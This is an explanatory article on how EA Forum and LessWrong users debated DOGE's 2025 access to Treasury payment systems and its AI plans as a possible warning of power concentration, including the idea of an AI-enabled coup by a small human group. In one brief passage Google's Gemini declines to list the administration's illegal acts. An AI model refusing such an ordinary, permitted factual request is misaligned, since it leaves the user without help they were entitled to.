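# The EA Forum and LessWrong debate on DOGE as a warning sign of AI power concentration

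## DOGE, the two forums and the warning of February 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a US government cost-cutting body that President Donald Trump created on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Its public face was Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI. Within three weeks, DOGE staff had entered the computer systems that pay most of the federal government's bills, and officials were describing plans to make artificial intelligence central to agency work.

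Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong argued over what this meant. The EA Forum is the main discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. LessWrong is the main site for rationalists, a community concerned with clear reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Some writers saw DOGE as an early case of power concentration, in which political or economic control shifts to a few people whom others can no longer check. Others saw ordinary cost-cutting or party fighting, and some doubted that their community should take the matter up at all.

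### What DOGE was and what it had done

DOGE was more a network of small teams than a department. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the structure in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). In an executive order, Trump renamed an existing White House technology office the United States DOGE Service, set up a temporary organisation within it, and told every agency head to form a DOGE team. Agency heads also had to give the central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems.

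Musk was a "special government employee", a category for outside experts whom the government hires for a limited time and exempts from some ethics rules. Stanger, in *Efficiency − or empire?*, described him as in charge of the renamed office. Members of the agency teams were formally employees of their agencies. Tom Krause, who led the Treasury's team while still chief executive of a software company, stated under oath in *Declaration of Thomas H. Krause* (2025) that he was not a DOGE employee but took high-level policy direction from DOGE and gave it regular progress reports. That makes it hard to separate DOGE's actions exactly from the Treasury's.

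Foreign aid was the first target. On 20 January Trump ordered agencies to pause foreign development assistance. By 9 February, according to *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025), DOGE had "effectively disbanded" the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main aid agency. At the Treasury, the top career official, David Lebryk, had resisted requests from Trump's transition team for access to payment data, and he soon left his post. Warren and Wyden (2026), two Democratic senators, cite press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a key role in pushing him out and then personally helped to let the DOGE team in.

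The systems belong to the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. An agency approves a payment and certifies it through the Secure Payment System (SPS). The bureau then runs the certified file through the Payment Automation Manager (PAM) and passes it to the Federal Reserve, which moves the money. Krause put the total at more than $5 trillion a year. Warren and Wyden say the bureau handles nearly 90% of all federal payments, in over 1.2 billion transactions. Press reports at the time often used a larger figure, as in Fortune's *Elon Musk’s 19- to 24-year-old aides take control of $6 trillion* (2025).

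Once an agency has certified a payment, the bureau must send it. Anyone able to rewrite the software could, in principle, stop money that Congress had approved. Former Treasury officials said in court that they feared DOGE might illegally stop payments to suit Musk's or the administration's political preferences. Senators Warren, Wyden and Reed quoted them in a letter to Bessent that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted on 12 February.

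### The dispute over Marko Elez's access

Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer who had worked for SpaceX and X, joined the Treasury on 21 January as the DOGE team's technical member. People then argued about whether he had write access, meaning permission to change a computer system or its data rather than only read it.

Officials denied this. On 4 February the Treasury Department assured Senator Warren that staff working with Krause would have read-only access, and that their review was not leading the Treasury to suspend or reject any payment. The same day, WIRED's *A 25-Year-Old With Elon Musk Ties Has Direct Access* (Elliott, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) reported, citing two sources, that Elez could write code on both PAM and SPS. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, a political news site, then reported that Elez had already made extensive changes to the code. His sources said the changes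 were live and seemed to create new ways of blocking payments while leaving less of a trace, though nobody had yet used them to block one. Techdirt's later headline, *A 25-Year-Old Is Writing Backdoors Into The Treasury’s $6 Trillion Payment System*, presented the backdoors as fact.

Elez resigned on 6 February for an unrelated reason. Nolan (2025) reports in *A 25-year-old staffer with Elon Musk’s DOGE was accidentally given permission* that The Wall Street Journal had linked him to an account with racist posts. Musk polled X users and promised to reinstate him. On 8 February a federal court barred the Treasury's DOGE team from the payment systems.

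Three days later, Joseph Gioeli, the career civil servant who oversaw the bureau's information security, gave a sworn account in a lawsuit that a group of states had brought. According to *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025), the bureau gave Elez a monitored laptop on 28 January, along with copies of the source code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Elez could edit those copies but could not transfer his edits to the live system. He got read-only access to PAM on 3 February. On 5 February staff connected him to the SPS database in a supervised session, and the next morning they discovered that they had mistakenly set his permissions to read/write. They corrected the setting. Gioeli stated that Elez had logged in only during that session, had changed nothing, and, to the best of Gioeli's knowledge, never knew that he could have made changes.

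WIRED was partly right, because the blanket assurance of read-only access was briefly false for SPS. But nothing in the affidavit indicates that Elez had write access to PAM, and Gioeli's account of the sandbox contradicts the story of altered live code. Gioeli's review of the logs was still preliminary when he signed the affidavit. He also conceded that the bureau had never before given one person such broad access, which fits poorly with the Treasury's comparison to auditors' access.

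Marshall's site, Talking Points Memo, still argued in *DOGE Treasury Update* that the filings left open whether Elez might have directed career staff to make changes instead of typing them himself. Krause's declaration lends this some support. From 31 January, the DOGE team and the bureau identified incoming payments with foreign-aid account codes and sent them to the State Department for review before the paying agency certified them. By 11 February they had flagged two batches. The State Department cleared the first, and the requesting agency cancelled the second. Krause swore that the bureau had never held back a certified payment. But while the Treasury was describing the team's work as an efficiency review, the team was helping to build a new checkpoint where payments could be stopped. The three senators emphasized this in their letter, and it seems to me a stronger complaint than the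 one about backdoors.

GAO's auditors, who call Elez "employee B", spent a year on the matter and reported in April 2026. They too found that he had been given write access to SPS by mistake and saw no evidence that he had changed any data. But they dated the error differently from Gioeli, placing it between 31 January and 1 February, before Elez had login details. If they are right, he never had write access that he could use. They also found that the request for his access had switched between read-only and read/write several times, and was for read/write when it was approved. The Treasury blamed confusion over those changes.

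GAO was more critical of how data was handled. Elez had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without permission, and Warren and Wyden said this may have exposed the details of more than 350 people. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO tested, and had given Elez a laptop before he agreed to its security rules. The fears about privacy and lax supervision were justified, though the claim that Elez rewrote the live payment code has not held up.

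### The AI plans

Evidence about DOGE's use of AI was thinner, since it came from press reports and leaked remarks rather than sworn statements. The Washington Post reported in early February that Musk's group had begun running sensitive agency data through AI programs to analyse spending and find cuts. An unnamed official told the paper that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines", though this was one person's interpretation of the motive. Neither the White House nor DOGE responded to requests for comment.

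The best-documented plans were at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing. Staff there heard of an "AI-first strategy" that would put AI at the centre of agency work and included a custom chatbot, GSAi. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who directed GSA's technology arm, also wanted a central repository of data for analysing government contracts. Salvaggio quotes a recorded meeting in which Shedd told his team that many programmes would still have to exist as the workforce shrank, and called this a "huge opportunity for technology and automation".

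Other claims were conjecture. Stanger warned about what would happen if Musk fed government data into Grok, xAI's chatbot, but she offered no evidence that anyone had done so. She also repeated the reports, contradicted by Gioeli's affidavit, that payment software had been altered.

### The warning

By then, critics outside the forums had worked out why such plans might matter even if every step were legal. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, published the clearest version of this argument in The Atlantic on 10 February. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes using AI to make government more efficient as a worthy aim and notes that the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development. Schneier and Sanders were worried about the replacement of civil servants.

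They argue that a president's order often does nothing until many public servants change what they do. Most of them outlast any one president, and each has some discretion over how to apply the law, which slows every new government, good or bad. To overcome this, a president has to replace tens of thousands of people. If AI systems did the work, a president could change the conduct of a whole agency by altering an instruction. The president could, for example, redirect welfare money from one group to another, pick new targets for immigration enforcement, or leave a favoured company alone. Congress would find it harder to get its intentions carried out, because written law always leaves room for judgment, and that judgment would be centralised.

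This scenario requires automation on a scale that nobody had attempted by February 2025, with systems good enough to keep agencies running, so Schneier and Sanders wrote about it conditionally. They also pointed to Taiwan, Singapore and Canada as places that were using AI in government more openly. The scenario does not require an AI system with aims of its own. The forums later developed a theory of the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that would otherwise need many human supporters. That theory rests on a similar idea, that the need for human cooperation acts as a check.

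Salvaggio, writing a day earlier for the website Tech Policy Press, thought the coup was already under way, "cubicle by cubicle". In his account, officials need only present AI as a plausible substitute for long enough to get rid of the staff, whether or not it is good at anything. The staff take with them the knowledge that defined the institution, so when the system fails, the agency depends on the technologists who built it. He thought the coup would be complete once an automated system took control of spending from Congress.

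He contrasted this with the fear of AI taking over the world by force, which he regarded as a myth that had led legislators to trust Silicon Valley with the technology. Many rationalists take that fear very seriously, so LessWrong users who shared his alarm about DOGE would have found the essay awkward to cite. Salvaggio also admitted that his scenario assumed a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, an idle Congress, and courts that a fast-moving team could evade. The court order of 8 February had already cast doubt on the assumption about the courts.

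### The forums and their customs on politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his essays on how to reason well. AI has since become one of the site's main subjects, as the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* explains, and much of the discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The EA Forum covers some of the same subjects but focuses on the more practical question of where money and effort will do the most good. Effective altruists commonly compare problems by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much anyone can do about it) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing).

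Both sites limit party politics without banning it. On LessWrong the custom goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers, backing those on their own side and attacking those on the other. He advised writers to avoid examples from current politics and to use Louis XVI if they needed one, but he did not ask them to be apolitical. The site's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* ask users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum, though members may write about nearly anything on their personal blogs there. The EA Forum has a similar division, which Lizka sets out in *Guide to norms on the Forum*. Posts for or against a candidate, and posts on policies with only a tenuous link to the movement's main causes, go into a "Personal Blog" category that the front page leaves out by default. Posts on policies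 that bear directly on those causes can stay on the front page.

A post about DOGE could fall on either side of these lines. It concerned a sitting president and a highly polarising businessman, but also who would control AI inside the world's most powerful government.

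## February 2025: LessWrong argues over access to the Treasury payment system

LessWrong users took up DOGE through WIRED's story about Marko Elez, in a thread titled "WIRED on: DOGE personnel with admin access to Federal Payment System", apparently opened by a user called Raemon. Commenters had mostly press reports to work from. Elliott and colleagues had written that Elez held many administrator-level privileges, and that such privileges typically let a person log into servers remotely, browse the entire file system, change other people's permissions, and alter or delete critical files. This general description did not establish what Elez could do at the Treasury or why he wanted the access.

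Critics in the thread complained that DOGE was treating sensitive systems recklessly and that its behaviour looked like the start of a coup. They did not always distinguish between the two complaints.

### Whether the access was normal

The main defence came from a commenter who wrote as someone familiar with management consulting and private equity. The commenter argued that outsiders who arrive to cut a company's costs often get administrator accounts quickly, because the usual red tape would keep data analysts from doing their work, and that the shake-up sometimes succeeds. The commenter considered what WIRED had described "pretty-darn-usual".

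A consultant who had worked on both private and government systems replied that government had good reason to be stricter. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. People lose their jobs for accidentally putting a classified document on the wrong system, even one the government owns and protects. If they do it on purpose, they can go to prison even if they never meant to sell anything to a foreign power. As the consultant understood it, DOGE had brought in people without the standard background investigation and computers without accreditation, and had given both unrestricted read and write access to classified data. The president could technically permit that, but the consultant knew of no written authorisation and called the risk unprecedented.

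The defender thought this was a fair objection, and that the security risk of 20 new administrators might be acceptable for a business but not for the federal government.

The consultant's argument fits some of DOGE's work better than the Treasury case. Trump's order of 20 January was a written instruction, but it covered only unclassified records and systems. According to Schneier on Security's *DOGE as a National Cyberattack*, uncleared DOGE staff had gained access to classified data from USAID, and the argument applies directly to that case. Payment records are also sensitive, but the rules for classified documents do not automatically apply to them.

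Even so, such access was not normal at the Treasury, as Gioeli later conceded under oath, and what consulting firms do elsewhere does not outweigh his testimony. Another critic in the thread had made a similar point by asking whether the defender had ever tried this in a commercial bank.

One participant hoped that somebody had vetted the new computers and kept them "airgapped", or cut off from other networks, and had assumed that DOGE would export data only into secured systems. They said they would think the operation reckless if the team had instead opened a massive leak for other nations to exploit. They called this a "crux", the rationalists' word for a point on which a person's view depends.

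Later evidence partly supports the commenter. Elez used the bureau's own monitored laptop, so the idea that outsiders were plugging in their own machines was wrong in his case. He did send payment information to another agency unencrypted, which was careless but much less serious than the leak the commenter had in mind.

Another commenter distrusted the security argument altogether and considered it self-serving to warn that reformers endanger national security by bypassing procedure. The commenter argued that officials risk a great deal by classifying too little and almost nothing by classifying too much, so they are likely to classify harmless documents. The commenter added that secrecy also keeps embarrassing material away from the public and from freedom-of-information requests.

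The reply accepted the point about incentives but said the Department of Defense knew the problem well. The department's written guidance forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment or cover up wrongdoing, and it audits classified data to catch such cases. The reply conceded that the department might still be doing too little, but argued that this did not make disregarding all the rules a good bet. Both comments were about how many documents should be secret, and someone who thinks the government classifies far too much could still want tight limits on who can alter a payment system.

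The consultant also denied that DOGE needed such access to find waste. GAO's auditors had identified billions of dollars in fraud, waste and abuse without breaching security or stopping lawful payments. The consultant credited GAO with fixing the programmes as well, which overstates its role, since it makes recommendations and the agencies have to carry them out. But a user who otherwise took DOGE's aims at face value supported the basic point in a later LessWrong comment, observing that Musk had not shown that anyone at USAID had committed fraud in the legal sense. Musk's examples were programmes he considered wasteful, and anyone could already look up most of them on USAspending.gov.

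The consultant said that stopping lawful payments would mean removing a very large "Chesterton's Fence", a barrier that nobody should remove before finding out why it is there. They had asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard chatbot model, what this might cost, and reported an estimate of $1 trillion to $5 trillion from effects such as higher borrowing costs and a smaller role for the dollar in foreign reserves. The figure depended on how rare and how targeted the refusals to pay were, and a chatbot's estimate of something that has not happened deserves little weight. The underlying reasoning, that people lend to the United States at low interest rates because they expect it to pay what it owes, is sounder.

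### What write access might have been for

The user who took DOGE's aims at face value also had an innocent explanation for the access. The Treasury's system appeared to run on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that is awkward for analysis, so a team studying the flow of payments would sensibly copy the data to a more modern server. If the old system could not export everything, the team might have needed write access to add that function, and perhaps to automate the export.

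The facts mostly contradict this guess, though it was a reasonable one. Elez was mistakenly given write permission for only one system, but GAO found that he could view, copy and print data from three, so he could copy records without being able to change them. The guess is not quite ruled out, because the approved request had asked for read/write access and somebody may have had a purpose in mind, but the mistake can be explained without a COBOL export.

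The same user's own worry was about DOGE's competence, which someone could doubt without suspecting it of wanting power. Musk had said he wanted to replace the payment system with one that used a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to tamper with. The user thought this was probably a good idea in principle, but that things would very likely go wrong if DOGE spent two months building a basic version and then tried to move all the government's payments onto it.

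### What the commenters meant by "coup"

After conceding some points about security, the defender asked whether security was people's real concern, because someone in the thread had called DOGE's behaviour "very coup-like". The defender found this baffling and wrote that coups do not tend to start with data scientists.

The critic who had asked about banks disagreed, arguing that coups commonly start when someone bypasses or purges a government's professionals and brings in their own people to control its key levers directly. The critic called the Treasury a big lever, whatever the newcomers' job titles, and described DOGE as one item in a longer list. According to the critic, the administration had also demanded the names of CIA employees, including covert ones, over an unclassified email system, asked for a list of FBI agents and threatened mass dismissals, fired federal prosecutors for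 bringing sound cases, purged military officers, and frozen government activities at short notice. The critic added that sowing chaos is another common coup tactic.

The user with the COBOL theory called talk of a Musk coup "silly", arguing that every coup begins with control of the army and police, and that DOGE was busy elsewhere. They also pointed to Tesla, which wanted to train its self-driving AI for Chinese roads. Chinese law kept the video that Tesla's cars recorded inside China, and American law barred Tesla from training AI models there. The user argued that Musk would have had the American rule changed if he had a dictator's power, but he could not because Trump's White House wanted to be tough on China. Musk had also accepted lower subsidies for electric cars, which would hurt Tesla, and the user took this as a sign that he sincerely believed in cutting spending.

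These people agreed on much of what had happened, including that DOGE had put its own people into the Treasury, but they differed over whether to call it a coup. If a coup has to begin with armed force, nothing DOGE did in a payments office could count as one, even if it had blocked every dollar that Congress approved. A broader definition requires only bypassing professionals to gain control of key levers of power. By that definition, a new government that dismisses many officials and installs allies is already some way towards a coup, even where the law allows it. Salvaggio had used the word differently, to mean a takeover by automation.

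The Tesla test is good evidence against the claim that Musk could override the president for his own benefit, but it doesn't address the critic's worry that power was moving towards the president. In a more careful statement that left out the word "coup", the critic wrote that, at a minimum, DOGE's work was openly shifting power to the executive, and within the executive to the president's office and a few agencies, at least one of which was new and had no backing from Congress. People can examine this claim about power concentration without first agreeing on a definition of a coup.

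The critic also did not predict that constitutional government was about to collapse. Courts were already issuing orders against the administration, and the critic did not expect it to defy them, at least for the time being. The critic's best explanation for DOGE's speed was that it wanted to do as much damage as possible before the orders arrived.

### Whether the acts were plainly illegal

The critic also wrote that some of the administration's conduct was "clearly illegal under black letter law", meaning rules so well established that lawyers do not dispute them. Another commenter challenged the critic to prove it and predicted that they could not. This commenter argued that a chief executive who restructures government departments is not plainly breaking any law.

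The critic declined to look up the statutes, saying there were too many violations to keep track of, but gave some examples from memory. The clearest was the dismissal of inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. The law requires the president to notify Congress before removing one, and the critic said Trump had tried to fire several without doing so. Another was impoundment, in which a president declines to spend money that Congress has appropriated. For DOGE's own conduct, the critic only linked to a Vox interview that listed possible violations.

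The two were arguing about different things. The challenger had defended a president's right to reorganise departments, and the critic answered with acts that specific statutes forbid or restrict. The dismissal of inspectors general was a good test, since a reader can settle whether it was legal by checking the date of the notice against the statute. But Trump dismissed those officials himself, so even a clear violation would not establish that DOGE's access to the payment system was illegal.

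The critic also rejected the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president must control the whole executive branch. In their example, Congress creates a Department of Cat Videos, gives it $10 million, and requires its director to be a calico cat whom the president may not dismiss. The president must then find the cat, keep it in office and spend the money. The critic thought that long precedent supported such laws and that the theory was dead. But they also thought that the current Supreme Court had almost no respect for precedent, and that the administration might be breaking rules partly to create test cases. That weakens the claim that the illegality was plain, because a president can break a rule and still hope to win if the Court may soon rewrite it.

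The user who had dismissed talk of a coup raised a different legal problem. They had not studied the law, but they had seen claims that DOGE was violating the Privacy Act of 1974 and statutes on information security, federal records and administrative procedure. The user thought the whole team might need pardons if a Democrat won the next presidential election, and that Trump would probably grant them, given the pardons Joe Biden had issued at the end of his term. Team members who had doubts could be told that there would be no pardon for those who refused to "play ball". In a later comment the user added that prosecution was mainly a risk if Trump fell out with Musk, in which case Trump would probably not pardon them either. This argument fits poorly with the user's confidence that nobody was seizing power, because a leader who can make pardons conditional on obedience can keep staff in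 line when the law ought to make them hesitate.

### Why this event, and how little it had to do with AI

The defender did not see why LessWrong was discussing this rather than the administration's other acts. They said that cutting red tape for data analysts sometimes works well, and that compiling lists of CIA officers or trying to take over Gaza seemed much more worrying, though they admitted to knowing less about such things.

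The critic's first answer was that Raemon had probably just happened to hear about this story. But they also thought it was typical of what mattered most. Trump had only talked about Gaza and Greenland, and his tariffs, however foolish, rested on powers that the critic believed Congress had given him. At the Treasury, people had acted in ways that the critic thought could change how the American government works. The story may also have suited the site because readers could discuss permissions and old software, which many of them understood, without starting from party politics.

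Neither of them gave AI as a reason, and hardly any of the argument concerned it. Tesla's driving software came up as a test of Musk's influence. The consultant had used GPT-4o for an estimate, and the critic had asked Google's Gemini to list the administration's illegal acts, which it declined to do. The argument came closest to DOGE's own use of AI in a footnote, where the critic quoted a December 2024 post by Luke Farritor, a member of the DOGE team, asking whether anyone had made language models specifically for converting documents from one format to another. The critic used the post to question whether such people were qualified data scientists. Schneier and Sanders's worry about replacing civil servants with software did not come up.

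*Monthly Roundup 27* (2025), a LessWrong post from the same month, similarly counted DOGE among the "non-AI aspects" of the Trump administration. It kept coverage of them to a minimum because too much else was going on and plenty of other people were writing about them.

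## From February 2025: should effective altruists get involved?

On the EA Forum, the main question was whether to respond to events in Washington. On 17 February 2025, the user Sanjay posted "Is American democracy at risk? Should we work on this?", which drew 43 comments, according to the EA Forum's *Electoral politics* page. Nine days earlier, SiebeRozendal (2025) had asked in *Further game board flipping* how the Trump administration was affecting effective altruism's priorities, and the only comment was his own.

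Sanjay wrote about the administration as a whole. He discussed Musk mainly as a rich donor who might pay to unseat members of Congress if they defied the president. He discussed DOGE's work through its results, above all the collapse of USAID.

### Sanjay's case

Sanjay thought it moderately likely that defending democracy in the United States would be a high-impact use of time or money. By "democracy" he meant good governance with checks and balances. He said he was no expert, had put speed ahead of quality, and mostly wanted feedback.

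He used effective altruism's three usual tests. He rated importance as high, probably very high, but did not estimate how likely the bad outcomes were. He called tractability unclear. He rated neglectedness as moderately high, because so many shocking things were happening at once that people could not respond properly to any of them. When news of nationwide protests soon followed, he added that he might need to revise his neglectedness rating.

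His ideas for action fell into three groups. The first was to strengthen existing checks, for example by donating to members of Congress whom Musk might target, or by protecting officials from harassment. The second was to respond to abuses through lawsuits, support for critical news organisations, and protest. The third was to prevent future abuses by keeping elections fair and stopping Trump from serving a third term. Sanjay named organisations for most of these but had done almost no research on them. He disclosed that a language model had drafted part of his appendix. When a commenter called this a bait and switch, he checked and edited the text.

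One of the seven possible harms on the list involved AI. Sanjay wrote that humans might be more likely to lose control of AI if tech billionaires wanted looser rules on it. Schneier and Sanders worried instead about civil servants being replaced with AI.

The cause was already familiar to effective altruists. According to the EA Forum's *Safeguarding liberal democracy* page, by June 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed it as a "potential highest priority", meaning that closer study might show it to be one of the world's top problems.

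### Money and skill

Most objections were about whether effective altruists could add anything. One commenter wrote that lawsuits were the main tool against authoritarianism in the United States, that others were already bringing them, and that effective altruists had no advantage there. The other obvious idea was to help Democrats win, but campaign tactics have only a limited effect on how people vote in national elections. The commenter thought the most plausible remaining project was changing state election law, for example to require officials to finish counting on election night.

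Another sceptic wanted a separate argument that each lawsuit was neglected. Some suits fail for lack of money or talent, but this commenter saw no shortage of either among Trump's opponents. The demand was fair, and Sanjay's general impression that people were overwhelmed did not meet it.

How crowded the field looks depends on which spending people count. Another forum post put spending on non-partisan protection of democracy at about $70 million a year, against more than $10 billion of partisan spending. In December, Ozy (2025) argued in *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* that small donors can add something however much money there is in politics overall, because federal law lets one person give a candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. Giving the maximum to everyone on Ozy's list would cost $64,000, and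 even Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind the movement's largest funder, could give those candidates no more than that. A commenter pointed out that Ozy did not compare the value of these donations with that of malaria nets.

Commenters disagreed more sharply about whether effective altruists were good at politics. One saw little evidence that they were and gave two counterexamples: the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and the role of people worried about AI safety in starting an AI arms race. This commenter suggested finding people who were good at politics and supporting them. Another user, who favoured more involvement, felt attacked on the community's behalf. This user expected effective altruists to add only what "some pretty smart and hardworking people" normally would, and pointed to the community's work on President Biden's AI orders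 and the UK's AI Security Institute.

A third participant replied that the Democrats had lost the 2024 election because Biden withdrew too late and the party would not move towards the centre on issues that were losing it votes, not because they lacked clever people. The commenter argued that adding more of them would not help if the people in charge ignored them, and that a movement of mostly white, highly educated and socially liberal people would struggle to understand why so many Latino voters had chosen Trump.

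These objections count against effective altruists running campaigns, but they have little bearing on evaluating existing groups. One supporter of involvement proposed evaluating democracy charities the way GiveWell evaluates global health charities. The same commenter thought that long-standing causes of the trouble, such as money in politics and the design of primaries, got too little attention because everyone was focused on the emergency.

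Others accepted that the problem was important but did not argue for getting involved. In *Benton's Quick takes*, a page of short posts, Benton found it plausible that protecting American democracy was the most important issue, since international cooperation on AI and pandemics might depend on it, but worried that the issue was not very tractable.

### How serious the danger was

One commenter disputed the danger. They did not think Trump would send the military after former officials, seek a third term, interfere with free elections or openly defy a court order. Though very uncertain, they also expected him to reduce the risk of nuclear or biological catastrophe, partly by helping to settle the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

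The disagreement was partly about the press. Sanjay had cited several articles as signs that Trump was willing to use the army against political enemies. The commenter looked at them briefly and found that all seemed to rest on one campaign remark, about using the National Guard or the military if "radical left lunatics" disrupted the election. The commenter read this as a plan to make sure the vote took place, and accused the press of twisting it. This check was useful because seven articles about one remark amount to one piece of evidence. But the commenter then assumed, without checking, that most of the 100 or more threats against opponents that NPR had counted were also misreported.

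Sanjay replied that his argument required only that officials fear Trump. If they believed he might punish them, they would stop acting as a check on him, whatever he intended. The commenter agreed that people were afraid but thought the fear unwarranted, and said that indulging it would encourage more fear. That is a reason to use calmer language, but it doesn't answer Sanjay's point about how frightened officials behave.

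They also disagreed about what democracy requires. The commenter thought officials answer to voters only because voters choose a president who can fire them, so limits on that power make government less democratic. Sanjay asked whether the government would make better decisions without independent watchdogs. The commenter said inspectors general "just write reports" and could never have achieved anything that Trump's appointees opposed.

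The argument about accountability is serious. A reader made it again under Ozy's December post, saying it is horrifying for officials to use government power without answering to anyone elected. But voters elect Congress too, and Congress wrote the law that requires notice before a president removes an inspector general. Reports also have value. Much of what the public knows about Marko Elez's access at the Treasury comes from GAO auditors, who also have no power to punish anyone.

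Before DOGE existed, people had already tried to settle the question of danger with a bet. In *Averting autocracy in the United States of America*, Michael_2358 (2024) asked in November 2024 how to prevent the worst outcomes of Trump's second term. One commenter called such fears hyperbolic and offered odds of 90 to 10 that the next election would be about as free and fair as those of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Someone who stakes $90 to win $10 breaks even if the chance of losing is 10%. Another commenter asked for 99 to 1, arguing that even a one-in-twenty chance of a rigged election would justify alarm. The first replied that nobody bets at the odds they believe, because they would expect no profit.

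The challenger did not expect the next election to be rigged either. They worried that Trump would weaken checks in ways that made a later election easier to rig, and one participant objected that this claim was unfalsifiable. Others suggested betting on ratings from V-Dem, a research institute that scores countries on how democratic they are. That would have been a better test, since a country can lose many checks on its government while still holding fair elections. Someone in Sanjay's thread wanted a public dashboard so that anxious people could follow the situation without constantly checking Twitter. A forecasting contest for a "U.S. Democracy Threat Index" followed in December 2025, with $10,000 in prizes.

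The threads may also understate how worried people were. One participant in the 2024 discussion warned that anyone who hoped to work with Trump's administration had good reason to say nothing. Another said the EA Forum was the second result in a web search for their own name.

### Who would govern when AGI arrived

Several commenters thought AI made it much more important who was in government. One called it a "major failure" that this administration would hold power when transformative AI might be close, and wished effective altruists had done more in the 2024 election. A sceptic answered that the election had not been close, that some effective altruists had preferred Trump, and that the movement had failed even at the easier task of getting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, into law. The sceptic added that effective altruists would have lost influence with the new government by choosing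 a side.

Another participant thought they had already lost some. Almost everyone this person knew of with power in the new administration had come through Twitter or the rationalist community, and effective altruists had been distancing themselves from both. The movement's main funder had also stopped supporting some right-wing and centrist projects.

One user doubted that less democracy would make people worse off, since its effect on economic growth was unclear, and cared more about the effects on animals. Someone replied that people feared a system that still looked democratic, in which Trump and Musk used the Justice Department to keep credible opponents off the ballot and Musk could stop any federal payment unless Trump prevented him. They said nobody was comparing democracy in general with its best alternatives.

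Musk is not known to have had that power, but the Treasury's DOGE team had helped set up a State Department review of foreign-aid payments, which was a limited version of it.

The most specific proposal about AI concerned Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One commenter wanted effective altruists to press its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the movement, to stop arguing for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to stay ahead of rivals such as China. The commenter also wanted Anthropic to cut its ties with Palantir, a data company that works for the military and intelligence agencies. They thought the most important question was how closely AI companies would be tied to the security state when AGI arrived. If the government was authoritarian by then, those ties could give it the means to stay in control permanently.

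The reply was that leaving Palantir would hardly change when AGI arrived or whether the United States became a "soft dictatorship", and that Anthropic's leaders would not act against their own interests because effective altruists asked them to. The person replying also feared a Chinese victory in AI and expected the United States to stay less dictatorial than China even in the worst case. The first commenter answered that this expectation assumed institutions change slowly, which might no longer be true once leaders could try to establish an AGI dictatorship. The proposal was weak as a practical plan, but the first commenter had identified a possible route from ordinary democratic decline to a lasting concentration of power, which Sanjay's post had not.

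### The proposal to influence DOGE

A LessWrong post, "DOGE might be worth influencing", took the opposite approach. It apparently dates from spring 2025, since it treats the tariffs and DOGE's plan to rewrite the Social Security system as recent news. Its author saw DOGE as an easy way to get concern about AI safety into the government.

The post describes DOGE as "a kind of middleware" between the president's circle and the agencies. Ordinary policies would still go through the usual channels, but when the White House wanted something that broke with norms or tested legal limits, it would turn to people it trusted to be loyal. A broad order leaves thousands of small decisions to whoever carries it out, so a few young engineers could make important choices. For example, staff who understood AI might spare the government's AI Safety Institute when looking for cuts.

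DOGE staff might also pass ideas upwards. The author admitted that Trump acts on impulse and sticks to beliefs he has held for years, such as his views on trade. But Trump had not campaigned on any detailed answer to powerful AI, so the people around him might have more influence on that issue. Outsiders could talk to DOGE staff, many of whom journalists had identified by name, or apply to join. The author thought joining offered more influence but could ruin someone's reputation.

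The post listed other risks. DOGE might not last, and it was so unpopular that its support could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Its staff might refuse to contradict Trump or Musk. Its job was to cut spending and tighten the president's control over money, which left little room for anything else. Telling officials that AI was dangerous might convince them that the United States had to build it first.

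Loyalty is the biggest problem for the plan. The White House would give DOGE sensitive work because its staff were loyal to the White House, and loyal staff are the least likely to use their discretion against its wishes. Schneier and Sanders had thought it safer to spread that discretion among many career officials. The LessWrong author hoped to educate the few people who would hold it instead.

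A commenter with "a different model of DOGE" thought its purpose was to provide a pretext for firing any official who might obstruct Trump. Someone investigating a crime could be fired along with a dozen people chosen at random, and the public would see only another round of efficiency cuts. The commenter gave no example, so this was a guess about motive. If it was right, briefing DOGE's staff on AI would achieve little, because their job would be to remove people who exercised independent judgment. The worry about DOGE's lifespan proved justified. In November 2025 the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE no longer existed, and later clarified that he meant as an independent agency.

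The idea of working through personal contacts came up again in the comments on *Politics is an EA blindspot*, a post arguing that effective altruists' reluctance to discuss politics had costs. The post called DOGE's cuts probably the decade's biggest event in global health, and a surprise to most people. A reader asked whether anyone could have prevented them, and if so, whether through politics or by "being friends with Musk". The second route was conceivable, because Musk had known William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, since they met at an effective altruism conference in 2015, according to a press profile quoted in *The EA movement needs to be able to disown rogue supporters*.

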